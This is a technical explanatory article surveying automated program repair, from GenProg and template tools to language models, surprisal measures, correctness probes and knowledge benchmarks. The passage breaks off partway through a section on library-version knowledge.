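# What large language models know about bugs, and where that knowledge fails in automated program repair

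## What is automated program repair, and what would a model have to know to do it?

Automated program repair is the attempt to have software fix bugs in other software. The motive is mostly economic. Projects ship with known bugs because the bugs outnumber the people who could fix them, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) puts maintenance at as much as 90 percent of a software project's cost. Normally a developer reads a bug report, finds the responsible lines, changes them and checks that nothing else broke. A repair system does some or all of this instead.

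*SequenceR* (Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Java class that stores a number called `bar` and has a method, `increment`, whose body is `return bar-1`. The minus sign is a bug, or fault, which is a defect in the code that makes the program behave differently from what its author intended. If `bar` is 5, `increment` returns 4. This wrong answer is a failure, the visible misbehaviour that a bug causes when the program runs. A patch is a proposed change to the code, written as lines removed and lines added. Here, the patch removes `return bar-1` and adds `return bar+1`. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a fixed input and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand, in this case 6.

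An oracle is any source of information about what the right behaviour is, such as a test, a specification, a crash or a person. The toy class has no tests, and its only oracle is the method's name. Java allows a method called `increment` to subtract one, so a programmer who knew all of Java but no English could not find the bug.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines program repair formally. Given a program P that does not satisfy its specification S, repair means finding the smallest change to P that produces a program P′ that does. Few projects have a specification complete enough for this, so researchers usually use the test suite instead. P′ must then pass every available test, including at least one that P fails. This makes the problem tractable, but it also means that P′ can pass every test and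 still contain the bug.

### Localize, generate, validate

The first step is fault localization, which means finding the file, function or line that contains the bug. The usual method is to compare the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing ones. Le Goues and colleagues illustrate it with nullhttpd, a small web server that did not check the declared length of an incoming request, so an attacker could declare a negative length and overwrite the server's memory. They ran two tests on a simplified version of the code. An ordinary page request, which worked, ran lines 1 to 12 and line 18. The attack ran lines 1 to 11 and lines 13 to 18. Lines 13 to 17 ran only in the attack, so the search for a fix concentrates there.

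Later tools turn the comparison into a score. Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2019), in *TBar*, rank statements by the Ochiai formula,

score = f / √(F × (f + p)),

where f is the number of failing tests that run the statement, p the number of passing tests that run it, and F the number of failing tests in all. In the web server, lines 13 to 17 score 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1, the lines that both tests run score 1 / √(1 × 2), about 0.71, and line 12 scores 0. With real programs the ranking is much muddier. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that the best methods place the buggy line among their top ten suspects 44 percent of the time. The approach also works badly when the fix is a line that ought to be there and isn't, since a missing line never runs.

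The system then generates candidate patches for the suspicious places, sometimes thousands of them, and validates each one by compiling the changed program and running the tests. A patch is plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct if it restores the intended behaviour, including where no test checks it. When Chen and colleagues ran SequenceR on 75 Java bugs that developers had each fixed by replacing a single line, it produced 2,321 patches, of which 761 compiled, 61 passed the tests and 18 were correct.

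No tool can certify correctness in this sense, so people judge it by hand, usually by asking whether the patch does the same thing as the gold patch, the fix that human developers merged. *CoCoNuT* (Lutellier, Pham and colleagues, 2020) had three of its authors compare each pair and counted a patch as correct only when all three agreed. Le Goues and colleagues had earlier used a looser standard, defining a repair as any change that makes the program pass its tests. In one of their examples, the directory server OpenLDAP crashed on malformed requests, and the patch deleted the whole loop that handled long message tags, which left the server able to read only 127 tags. They judged this acceptable because the protocol defines only about 30 tags for such requests. They may well be right, but their argument depends on the protocol, and no test in the suite could have settled it.

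### Before language models

GenProg, whose first version dates from 2009, treats repair as a search over edits. It keeps a population of 40 variants of the broken program and changes them at random by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of one statement after another, or swapping two statements. Each variant scores one point for every previously passing test that it still passes and ten points for passing the test that exposed the bug. GenProg keeps the best variants, exchanges parts between them and mutates them again, for up to ten generations. It then removes every edit that isn't needed to pass the tests.

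GenProg inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program which mishandles a case in one place handles it properly in another. This was true of nullhttpd, where a different function already checked the declared length, and the evolved five-line patch sent the dangerous requests through that function. Across 16 C programs, an average of 77 percent of runs produced a repair. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes a larger trial the same year in which GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs at about $8 each, where fixing a bug still meant passing the tests.

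Template systems reuse patterns that recur in human fixes. Liu and colleagues collected 35 such patterns from the research literature and built them into TBar, a tool for Java. The patterns include wrapping a statement in a check that a variable is not null, replacing one comparison operator with another, and calling a different method that takes the same arguments. TBar tries the patterns that fit a suspicious statement, fills in the blanks with code from the same file, and stops at the first patch that passes the tests. On 395 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, it found plausible patches for 81 and correct ones for 43. When Liu and colleagues supplied the exact location of each bug, the figures rose to 101 and 74.

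Even then, about four bugs in five stayed unfixed. Some needed a pattern that nobody had collected. Others needed an ingredient that TBar couldn't find because it searches only the file that contains the bug. For example, one bug in a charting library needed the function `ImageMapUtilities.htmlEscape`.

Translation models do not need hand-collected patterns. SequenceR treats buggy code as one language and fixed code as another, and learned to translate between them from 35,578 one-line fixes in the histories of open-source Java projects. Its input is the buggy line, the method around it, and the variables and method signatures of the rest of the class, cut off at 1,000 tokens (a token here is a name, a number or a symbol). Because programmers invent names freely, the training code contained 567,304 distinct tokens, but the network's vocabulary held only the 1,000 most common. A copy mechanism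 therefore lets the network also take tokens directly from the input. On 4,711 fixes that it had not seen in training, SequenceR reproduced the developer's line exactly in 950 cases, or 20 percent.

CoCoNuT scaled this up to 3.2 million Java changes and combined ten networks. Learning from other people's code helped it fix a bug in Closure, Google's JavaScript compiler. The code searched for the first dot in a name with `indexOf` when it should have searched for the last one with `lastIndexOf`. TBar could not produce this patch because `lastIndexOf` was not among the ingredients available to it. CoCoNuT's training data contained a similar substitution in code that handled message templates.

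Lutellier and colleagues compared the systems on 393 Defects4J bugs, using results for which each system was given the bug's location.

| System | Where its edits come from | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with a plausible patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (Java version) | other statements in the same program | 6 | 16 |
| TBar | 35 hand-collected patterns | 52 | 85 |
| SequenceR | 35,578 past one-line fixes | 12 | 19 |
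| CoCoNuT | 3.2 million past changes | 44 | 85 |

SequenceR's numbers are small partly because it attempts only one-line replacements. TBar's count is lower here than the 74 that Liu and colleagues reported, possibly because in their experiment TBar examined every candidate instead of stopping at the first plausible one.

In 2020, TBar's hand-collected patterns still beat CoCoNuT, a neural system trained on millions of examples, although 19 of CoCoNuT's 44 correct fixes were for bugs that TBar missed. In *CURE*, Jiang, Lutellier and Tan (2021) argued that neural systems fell short because the candidates they could generate often didn't include the right fix, and because their search for likely outputs ignored the strict syntax of code. A model trained on pairs of buggy and fixed lines sees many repairs but little other code.

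In pretraining, the first stage of their training, large language models learn to predict text and code from a very large collection in which bug fixes are a small part. Zhang and colleagues found 189 papers that applied such models to repair between 2020 and September 2025. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 63 systems by how they use the model: further training on repair data, a single prompt, a scripted pipeline that calls the model several times, or a coding agent, which is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself in a loop.

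### Where the test bugs come from

Real bugs are hard to extract from a project's history and hard to reproduce, so for a long time researchers commonly planted artificial ones instead. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) contained 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, and has since grown to 854 bugs from 17 projects. Its maintainers require that each bug was reported and that developers fixed it in one commit (a saved set of changes) by changing source code, not configuration or documentation. The maintainers remove unrelated edits from that commit, and at least one test must reliably fail before the fix and pass after it.

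A repair system working on Defects4J gets the buggy program and its tests, including the failing one. Developers may have written the failing test after they understood the bug, so it may help the system more than a user's test would. In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the tests that users had supplied in the original reports for 100 of the bugs. Developers had adopted only 20 percent of these as submitted. In one case, a user reported a crash in a text-handling library with a single emoji as the example, and the developer committed a test with that emoji and three other characters. Repair tools produced fewer correct patches, and took longer, when they had only the users' tests. Results on Defects4J therefore somewhat overstate how well a tool would do with users' tests.

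SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve issues, which are written reports of bugs or requests that users or developers file on sites such as GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's whole repository (all its files) as it stood before the fix, and it returns a patch. The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and pass once the fix is in. Regression tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before.

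The model isn't told which line to fix and has no failing test to run, so it can't make the comparison that narrowed nullhttpd down to five lines unless it first writes a failing test from the description. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on that set because of flawed tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training.

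### One bug in Django

One of those 500 problems is small enough to follow from end to end. Django is a widely used Python framework for building websites, and it includes code that checks whether a proposed username is acceptable. The issue carries the title "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". The check relies on a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings, and the fix changes its last symbol:

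```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The caret stands for the start of the text. The square brackets hold the allowed characters, which are letters, digits and the underscore (all covered by `\w`), the full stop, the at sign, the plus and the hyphen. The plus after the brackets means "one or more of these". If the dollar sign is read as the end of the text, the original pattern looks right.

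In Python, though, `$` matches both at the very end of the text and just before a final newline, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. These rules are easy to get wrong because the same symbols behave differently in other languages. In JavaScript, `$` by default matches only at the very end, so the original pattern would have been correct. In Perl, `\Z` also matches just before a final newline, so the Django fix would have changed nothing.

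To see that this rule causes a bug, a fixer has to follow the code as it runs. Suppose the name is `alice` followed by a newline. Django's validator searches the text for the pattern and raises an error if it finds no match. The bracketed part matches the five letters and stops at the newline, which is not an allowed character. The `$` then matches there because the newline is the last character in the text. The search succeeds, so the validator accepts the name with the newline attached. The validator would have rejected the name with the same pattern if it had called Python's `fullmatch`, which requires the pattern to match the entire text. The bug depends on both the pattern and how the surrounding code applies it.

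The model would also have to know where the code is. The issue mentions a `UsernameValidator`, but Django has no class of exactly that name. The pattern is in two classes in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, one for English letters and one for letters of any alphabet. A patch that changed only one of them would leave the bug in the other.

None of this settles whether a newline at the end of a username is wrong. The original line is legal Python and runs without a crash. The evidence of the project's intent is an error message just below the pattern, which lists letters, numbers and five punctuation marks as the characters a name may contain, but not newlines. Even so, Django's developers had to choose between rejecting such a name and silently trimming the newline. They chose to reject it, though nothing in the rules of Python favours either choice.

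The older systems would have struggled here even if they had worked on Python. GenProg moves whole statements and never edits inside one, so it would have needed a copy of the correct line somewhere else in Django. TBar has a pattern for replacing one fixed value with another, which is the right shape of edit, but it takes the replacement from the same file, and that file contained two copies of the faulty expression and no sound one. A model that has absorbed Python's manual and a large share of the world's Python code has no such difficulty with the symbol itself. (It may not even need the rule: Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, recited this patch when OpenAI gave it little more than the problem's identifier.)

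The four kinds of knowledge differ in where a model could get them. It can learn the rules of a language in pretraining and apply them to every project. It can work out how code runs by reasoning through it or by running it. The location of the relevant code is specific to one repository and changes as people edit it, so the model generally has to search for it. The project's intended behavior is sometimes recorded in an error message, a test or the issue itself. When it isn't, only the people who run the project can supply it.

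## What do models learn about bugs from reading code?

Nobody marks the bugs in the code that a language model reads during pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on enough Java, a model that has just read `for (int i = 0; i` puts most of its probability on `<` because most loops continue that way, and it needs no rule about arrays to do this.

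The probabilities a model assigns to code carry some information about bugs. Published code mostly works, so the correct form of a line should appear more often than any particular mistake in it, and the model should assign the mistake a lower probability.

### Measuring how unusual a line is

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/32 has 5 bits. For a line of N tokens, the mean surprisal is

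S = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | context),

where tᵢ is the i-th token and the context is whatever surrounding code the model can see. Repair papers usually call this quantity entropy, and they call code with low entropy natural.

Suppose a Java loop should visit every element of an array called `items`, but its condition is `i <= items.length;` instead of `i < items.length;`. Java numbers array elements from 0, so the loop runs one step past the end and crashes. The probabilities in the table are invented.

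| Token | Probability in the buggy line | Bits | Probability in the fix | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `<=` or `<` | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `items` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `.` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `length` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `;` | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mean | | 12/6 = 2.0 | | 7/6 ≈ 1.2 |

The bug raises the surprisal at `<=`, which is unusual at that point in a loop. It also raises the surprisal at the semicolon, because programmers who use `<=` in that position normally write `- 1` first. The fix lowers the mean surprisal by about 0.8 bits.

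Before large language models existed, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) tested whether buggy code is less predictable than other code in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, using ten open-source Java projects. Their model only counted how often each token followed the few tokens before it, in the project's other files and in the current one. They collected 8,296 commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and treated the deleted lines as buggy and the added lines as fixed. In commits that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines averaged about 1.7 bits more surprisal (a measure of how unlikely the code is under the model) than other lines, and the fixes lowered it by about 1.6 bits. In the networking library Netty, for example, a developer had called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file called `trySuccess`, and the fix cut the line's surprisal from 6.0 bits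 to 1.3.

When Ray and colleagues included commits that deleted up to 30 lines, the surprisal gap between buggy and other lines shrank to about 0.8 bits, possibly because large fixes also change lines that had no bug. Even the larger gap is modest, at 0.56 standard deviations. If surprisal followed a bell curve, a random buggy line would have higher surprisal than a random clean one about 65% of the time. Clean lines are also far more common, so most lines with high surprisal have no bug. For example, one new logging statement had high surprisal only because the project had nothing like it yet.

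Buggy lines can also have low surprisal. A developer copied a line that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copy had low surprisal because the same text already appeared elsewhere in the project, and correcting it raised the surprisal by 5.75 bits. Ray and colleagues found that inspecting the 5 percent of lines with the highest surprisal would do only 17 percent better than picking lines at random. Comparing each line with others of the same kind (loop headers with loop headers, for example) and weighting each kind by its history of bugs raised the score to more than twice that of random picking.

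### Repair by filling in a blank

The translation systems described earlier needed thousands or millions of past fixes. But if a model assigns higher probability to correct code, a repair tool can hide the suspicious line and have the model predict what belongs there. Xia and Zhang (2022), in *Less Training, More Repairing Please*, built the first tool of this kind, AlphaRepair, on a model called CodeBERT. CodeBERT had no training on repair. It had learned from over six million functions in six programming languages by predicting a small share of blanked-out tokens in each function from the code on both sides.

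AlphaRepair replaces the suspicious line with a row of blanks and keeps the old line in the input as a comment. The length of the right fix is unknown, so the tool tries many lengths, up to ten tokens longer than the original. It also tries blanking only the start or end of the line, or a single part such as a method name, an argument or a comparison operator. CodeBERT fills each row from left to right, and the tool keeps the 25 most probable partial lines at every step.

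The probabilities from this stage are rough, because CodeBERT computes them while the blanks further right are still empty. AlphaRepair therefore scores each finished line again. It hides one token at a time, gets the probability of that token given everything else, and averages the logarithms:

joint score = (1/n) × Σ log C(T, tᵢ),

where T is the finished line, n is the number of tokens that CodeBERT generated and C(T, tᵢ) is the probability of token tᵢ when only that token is hidden. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is mean surprisal with the sign reversed. The tool then compiles and tests the candidates, starting with the highest score.

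Given the location of each bug, AlphaRepair correctly fixed 74 of 391 Defects4J bugs, against 68 for TBar and 65 for Recoder, a neural system trained on past fixes. Without the location it fixed 50, one more than Recoder. The gap was much wider on 82 one-line bugs that the maintainers of Defects4J had added later, where AlphaRepair fixed 36, Recoder 11 and TBar 8. The older tools' patterns and training may have suited the original bugs better than bugs in general. (CodeBERT's training data contained the developers' fixes for 15 of the bugs that AlphaRepair repaired, but the tool still repaired all 15 after Xia and Zhang had disguised the code.)

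The method depends heavily on the original line and on the tests. Only 20 of the 74 fixes came from blanking the whole line, and most of the others kept part of the original. The second round of scoring moved the correct patch up from 612th place to 418th on average, so the tests still had to eliminate hundreds of wrong candidates.

In one of the later Defects4J bugs, the code compared a name with a list of HTML tags that lacked `"script"`. AlphaRepair produced the right patch, along with others that inserted `"head"`, `"html"` and `"font"`. CodeBERT had learned enough in training to predict that another HTML tag would fit, but the tests were needed to determine which tag this program was supposed to handle.

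In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) repeated the experiment with nine models of up to 20 billion parameters. Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code, did best. On 80 one-line Defects4J bugs, it fixed 32 when given only the code before the bug and 39 when also given the code after it. They also gave it whole buggy functions without marking where the bug was, in a prompt with two example fixes. In all, Codex fixed 99 of the 255 bugs that could be fixed within one function, compared with 67 for AlphaRepair.

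Some of these fixes drew on more than the patterns in nearby code. One function computed the p-value of a statistical test and lost precision when an intermediate result came very close to 1. Codex replaced the calculation with a more numerically stable one. This change matches none of the common repair templates, but it is consistent with Codex having been trained on a lot of text about statistics.

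Xia and colleagues also compared the mean surprisal of the patches. For Codex's one-line patches, it was 0.19 for correct patches, 0.28 for plausible ones and 0.57 for those that failed the tests. When Codex filled in longer gaps, the figures were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.50. Passing patches had lower mean surprisal than failing ones in both settings, but in the longer gaps the mean was the same for correct and plausible patches.

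### Surprisal as a help to older tools

Code with low surprisal is predictable but not necessarily correct. Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, point out that a model may give a better average score to a subtly wrong solution spread over several plain lines than to a correct but dense one-liner. They also argue that judging correctness requires information about tests and developers' intentions that the code alone doesn't contain. They therefore used surprisal to reorder the output of existing tools instead of having the model write patches.

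For fault localization, they hid each line of a file in turn and measured its surprisal with three open models. InCoder did best. Like CodeBERT, it had learned to fill gaps using the code on both sides. The table gives results on 395 Defects4J bugs. LLMAO is a localizer that adds layers to a language model and trains them on known bugs.

| Ranking method | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in the top five |
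|---|---|---|
| Ochiai formula | 24 | 94 |
| InCoder surprisal alone | 38 | 116 |
| Ochiai's top six, reordered by InCoder surprisal | 55 | 141 |
| LLMAO | 87 | 149 |
| LLMAO's top six, reordered by InCoder surprisal | 81 | 151 |

InCoder outperformed the Ochiai formula without running any tests, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Ochiai often gives several lines the same score because lines that always run together have identical counts, and surprisal breaks these ties. Adding surprisal to LLMAO gave almost no improvement and lowered the number of bugs that LLMAO ranked first.

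For patches, Yang and colleagues subtracted the surprisal of the new code from that of the old. A positive difference means the patch made the code more predictable, as in the loop example (about 0.8). They had TBar generate up to 100 patches per bug and tested them in order of this difference. On average, they reached the first passing patch 24 tests earlier, although the median saving was only five. The saving matters because TBar spends 92 percent of its time running tests.

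One bug in a charting library needed a null check. TBar's 19th candidate patch passed every test but was wrong, and the correct patch came much later. When the candidates were reordered by surprisal, both came up within six attempts. The surprisal difference was 0.25 for the correct patch, −1.18 for the wrong patch that passed the tests and −0.39 for a patch that failed them. The correct patch ranked highest of the three, but the patch that failed the tests ranked above the wrong one that passed.

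Yang and colleagues then ranked 1,290 plausible patches for 197 bugs, with exactly one correct patch for each bug. Ranking by the difference in surprisal put the correct patch first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, a ranking tool that uses code similarity and test coverage. In a separate collection of 2,147 patches, they accepted every patch that lowered the surprisal, which let through about 38 percent of the incorrect ones. So surprisal is useful for choosing among patches when one of them is correct, but much weaker as a test of whether a given patch is correct.

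### Common mistakes are probable too

The argument for surprisal assumes that mistakes are rare. Some are not, and a model trained to imitate public code learns those as well.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) measured this with a collection of one-statement bugs from 1,000 Java projects. Each bug matches one of 16 patterns, such as using the wrong variable or calling the wrong method with the right arguments. Such bugs are hard to find but easy to fix once found. Jesse and colleagues dropped duplicates and any bug whose fix came with other changes, which left 16,899. They gave each model the code before the faulty statement, let it write the next 64 tokens, and checked whether the result matched the historical bug or its fix.

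| Model | Wrote the known bug | Wrote the known fix | Wrote neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion parameters | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex, largest version | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| Codex, with a comment added | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 | 1.03 |

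Codex wrote the bug about twice as often as the fix. Most of the completions that matched neither were wrong. Jesse and colleagues inspected 401 of these for each family of models, and about 90 percent differed from both the bug and the fix in substance. The two-to-one ratio doesn't apply to code in general, because every test case is a place where a human had already made a mistake. Memorization of these files is unlikely to explain the ratio, because developers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019 and the earliest training data dates from 2020. The current version of each project therefore contained the fix, although older copies may have survived elsewhere.

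The bugs and the fixes that Codex wrote had nearly the same surprisal, so its probabilities did not distinguish them. Both were more predictable than its other completions. This is consistent with the result from Ray and colleagues, who measured an average over all kinds of bugs. Bugs that look normal are harder for reviewers to notice, so they last longer. In the original projects, the bugs that Codex reproduced had taken a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix.

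The last row of the table shows the results when Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment before the statement. Codex wrote more than twice as many fixes, but the comment generator was given the fixed line, so its comment could reveal what the code was meant to do. Comments generated from the buggy line still helped Codex, but less. With them, it wrote 1.56 bugs for every fix. These misleading comments made the smaller models worse. Part of the improvement therefore came from the comment's information about the code's purpose, which the model could not reliably infer from the preceding lines.

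Two years later, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) repeated the exercise with seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On bug-prone code, the models wrote almost as many buggy completions as correct ones (about 149 to 151). GPT-4 completed 12 percent of these cases correctly, compared with 30 percent for ordinary code. Of the models' bugs, 44 percent were identical to the historical ones. Method calls, return statements and variable declarations were especially error-prone, and existing post-processing methods did not reduce the errors much. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates for current models may well be lower. But the cause remains, since pretraining still rewards a model for predicting whatever programmers wrote, including their mistakes.

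### Signals inside the model

A model's output probabilities combine everything that makes a token likely, but its internal calculations might distinguish code that is wrong from code that is merely unusual. At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from hidden states whether a program is correct.

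Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared four models' hidden states on correct and incorrect solutions to programming exercises. They paired each exercise's reference solution with a model-written attempt that failed the tests. The differences between the two gave them a direction in the space of hidden states, and they scored a new program by how far its hidden state lay along this direction. The score picked out correct programs better than either the probability the model assigned to the code or the model's stated confidence.

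One exercise asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The failed attempt stepped through the odd positions instead. The code is fluent and has a single wrong number, and the score correctly ranked it below the reference solution.

The signal was fairly weak, however. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a follow-up by Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), reports that the original method's best accuracy was 41 to 63 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark, while guessing among four programs would give 25 percent. The accuracy also changed with the choice of exercises used to find the direction. Besides the bug, the two solutions in the example have different variable names, and one uses a loop while the other uses a single expression. The direction might therefore have captured style as well as correctness.

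Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by making pairs that differed only in the fault. They took correct solutions, planted small errors such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and varied the rest in ways that changed how the code looked but not what it did. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that call software libraries, the resulting direction separated the planted bugs from the correct versions with high accuracy, but it did not carry over to ranking programs that models had written. One possible reason is that a planted error in otherwise tidy code is improbable, so the direction may have been partly measuring surprisal again. They also tried 576 combinations of model, data and method on the original kind of pairs, and no configuration was best overall. All four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

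Probes may work better when each targets a narrower class of bugs. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) trained a separate probe for each type of security vulnerability, using little training data, and found that the probes detected vulnerable code about as well as earlier purpose-built detectors. When a probe indicates that the model is about to write its type of vulnerability, the system adjusts the model's hidden states.

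Other probes seem to detect how hard a problem is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had read a programming problem but not yet written any code. The probe reached an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from the length of the prompt. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. Since there was no code yet to contain a bug, the probe can only have picked up whether the model was likely to succeed at that problem.

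Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether such signals carry over to other code. They used two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and compared six predictors that never run the program. They trained predictors on one benchmark and tested them on the other, using BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles. They also trained on solutions in one language and tested on another, using Python, C++ and Java.

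They first asked whether a predictor could identify correct programs. The predictors carried over fairly well between the benchmarks, but largely because they recognized problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several attempts at the same problem.

They also had each model say in one word whether a program was correct, and tried to predict when that verdict was right. No predictor carried over reliably between benchmarks, but one did well between languages on the Qwen model. To find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, Campos and colleagues copied parts of it from one program's run into another's and checked whether the verdict changed. A probe trained on the controlling part alone beat the model's own confidence by 0.11 AUC in the original language and by 0.09 in a new one. On gpt-oss-20b, no method stood out.

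A repair system has to choose among candidate patches for the same bug, and these predictors are bad at comparing such patches. A probe that recognizes difficult bugs could help decide when to run more tests or call a stronger model, but it would help little in choosing a patch.

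## How well do models know software engineering terms, rules and libraries?

A model's probabilities and hidden states carry knowledge that never appears in its output. Programmers also rely on knowledge they could write down, such as what a term means, which arguments a function takes, which package contains the function and why a module exists. Researchers can test a model for this knowledge by asking it questions and marking the answers.

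### Definitions from a standard

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 is a dictionary of software engineering with 5,381 definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can tell these definitions from subtly altered copies. The models failed to recognize many of the originals but were better at spotting the alterations. The researchers had expected the models to miss many of the alterations and recognize the originals almost perfectly, because the originals were probably in their training data.

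Ejaz and colleagues altered the definitions automatically. In 2,678 of them, they deleted one qualifying phrase. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of redundant elements that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs in a primary element", and the altered copy ends at "occurs". In another 1,940, they replaced nouns and technical adjectives with words of related meaning. In the definition of an ontology, "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects". They chose most replacements by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, and picking words close to the original that weren't synonyms. Neither method worked on the remaining 763 definitions, many of them very short, which left 4,618 pairs of original and altered definitions.

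Each model saw one definition at a time, answered True or False, and explained its answer. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of correct definitions a model accepts and the share of falsified definitions it rejects. Either share alone can mislead, because a model that always answers False rejects every falsified definition without knowing anything. Its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

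| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Falsified definitions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before it answers) caught the most falsified definitions, but mostly because it tended to reject definitions in general, including 84 percent of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 tended to accept them. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of each model's explanations and found that Opus had identified the flaw in 62 percent of the sampled cases where it wrongly accepted a definition. If the sample is representative, Opus identified the actual flaw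 in about 78 percent of the falsified definitions but rejected only 63 percent of them.

Sometimes a model repaired an altered definition without noticing the change. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both accepted the shortened definition of standby redundancy, and GPT-5.2 restored the missing words by explaining that the standby element takes over when the primary element fails. Opus also accepted a definition of demand paging that omitted where the pages go, and described them being loaded into main memory. Both models knew the concepts well enough to complete the definitions, and so they overlooked the gaps. This could hurt program repair, where the bug is often a missing condition.

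The study has a serious problem, however. Its published prompt asks whether "this technical definition" is correct, with a slot only for the definition. The printed example definitions don't include the term, and Ejaz and colleagues don't discuss the omission among the threats to their results. If the experiment ran as printed, the models weren't given the term that each definition was supposed to define.

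It is hard to judge whether a definition is correct without seeing the term it defines. For example, the definition of "conversational" still describes a real kind of interaction after the phrase "between the user and the system" is removed. A model that rejects a correct definition may only be objecting to a phrase with no subject. In the standby redundancy case, the model may have had to guess the concept from the text and then judge the text against that guess. Every model except Opus caught at least 95 percent of the word replacements, but these often made the text incoherent, so a model could detect them without knowing the vocabulary.

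Showing models a term with both versions of its definition and asking which one is right would remove this problem and the bias towards yes or no. Without such a test, the results show only that models judge definitions poorly in isolation, not how well they know the terms.

### Functions that change between versions

A program can check answers to questions about libraries. A library is code that other programs call, and its API is the set of functions it offers, along with their arguments. Maintainers add, change and remove functions between versions, and many projects stay on an old version for years, so a patch has to work with the version the project uses. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) notes that GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode, a 2024 benchmark covering 300 libraries, than on ordinary coding benchmarks.

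Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *LibEvoBench*, from 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They installed each version, listed its public functions and compared the lists. They call functions that stayed the same throughout stable and the others evolving. In the roughly 125,000 test items, a model must fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or write out a function's arguments for a given version. The table gives average scores for the best model of each family and for GPT-5.5. No model could use tools or reason before answering.

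| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
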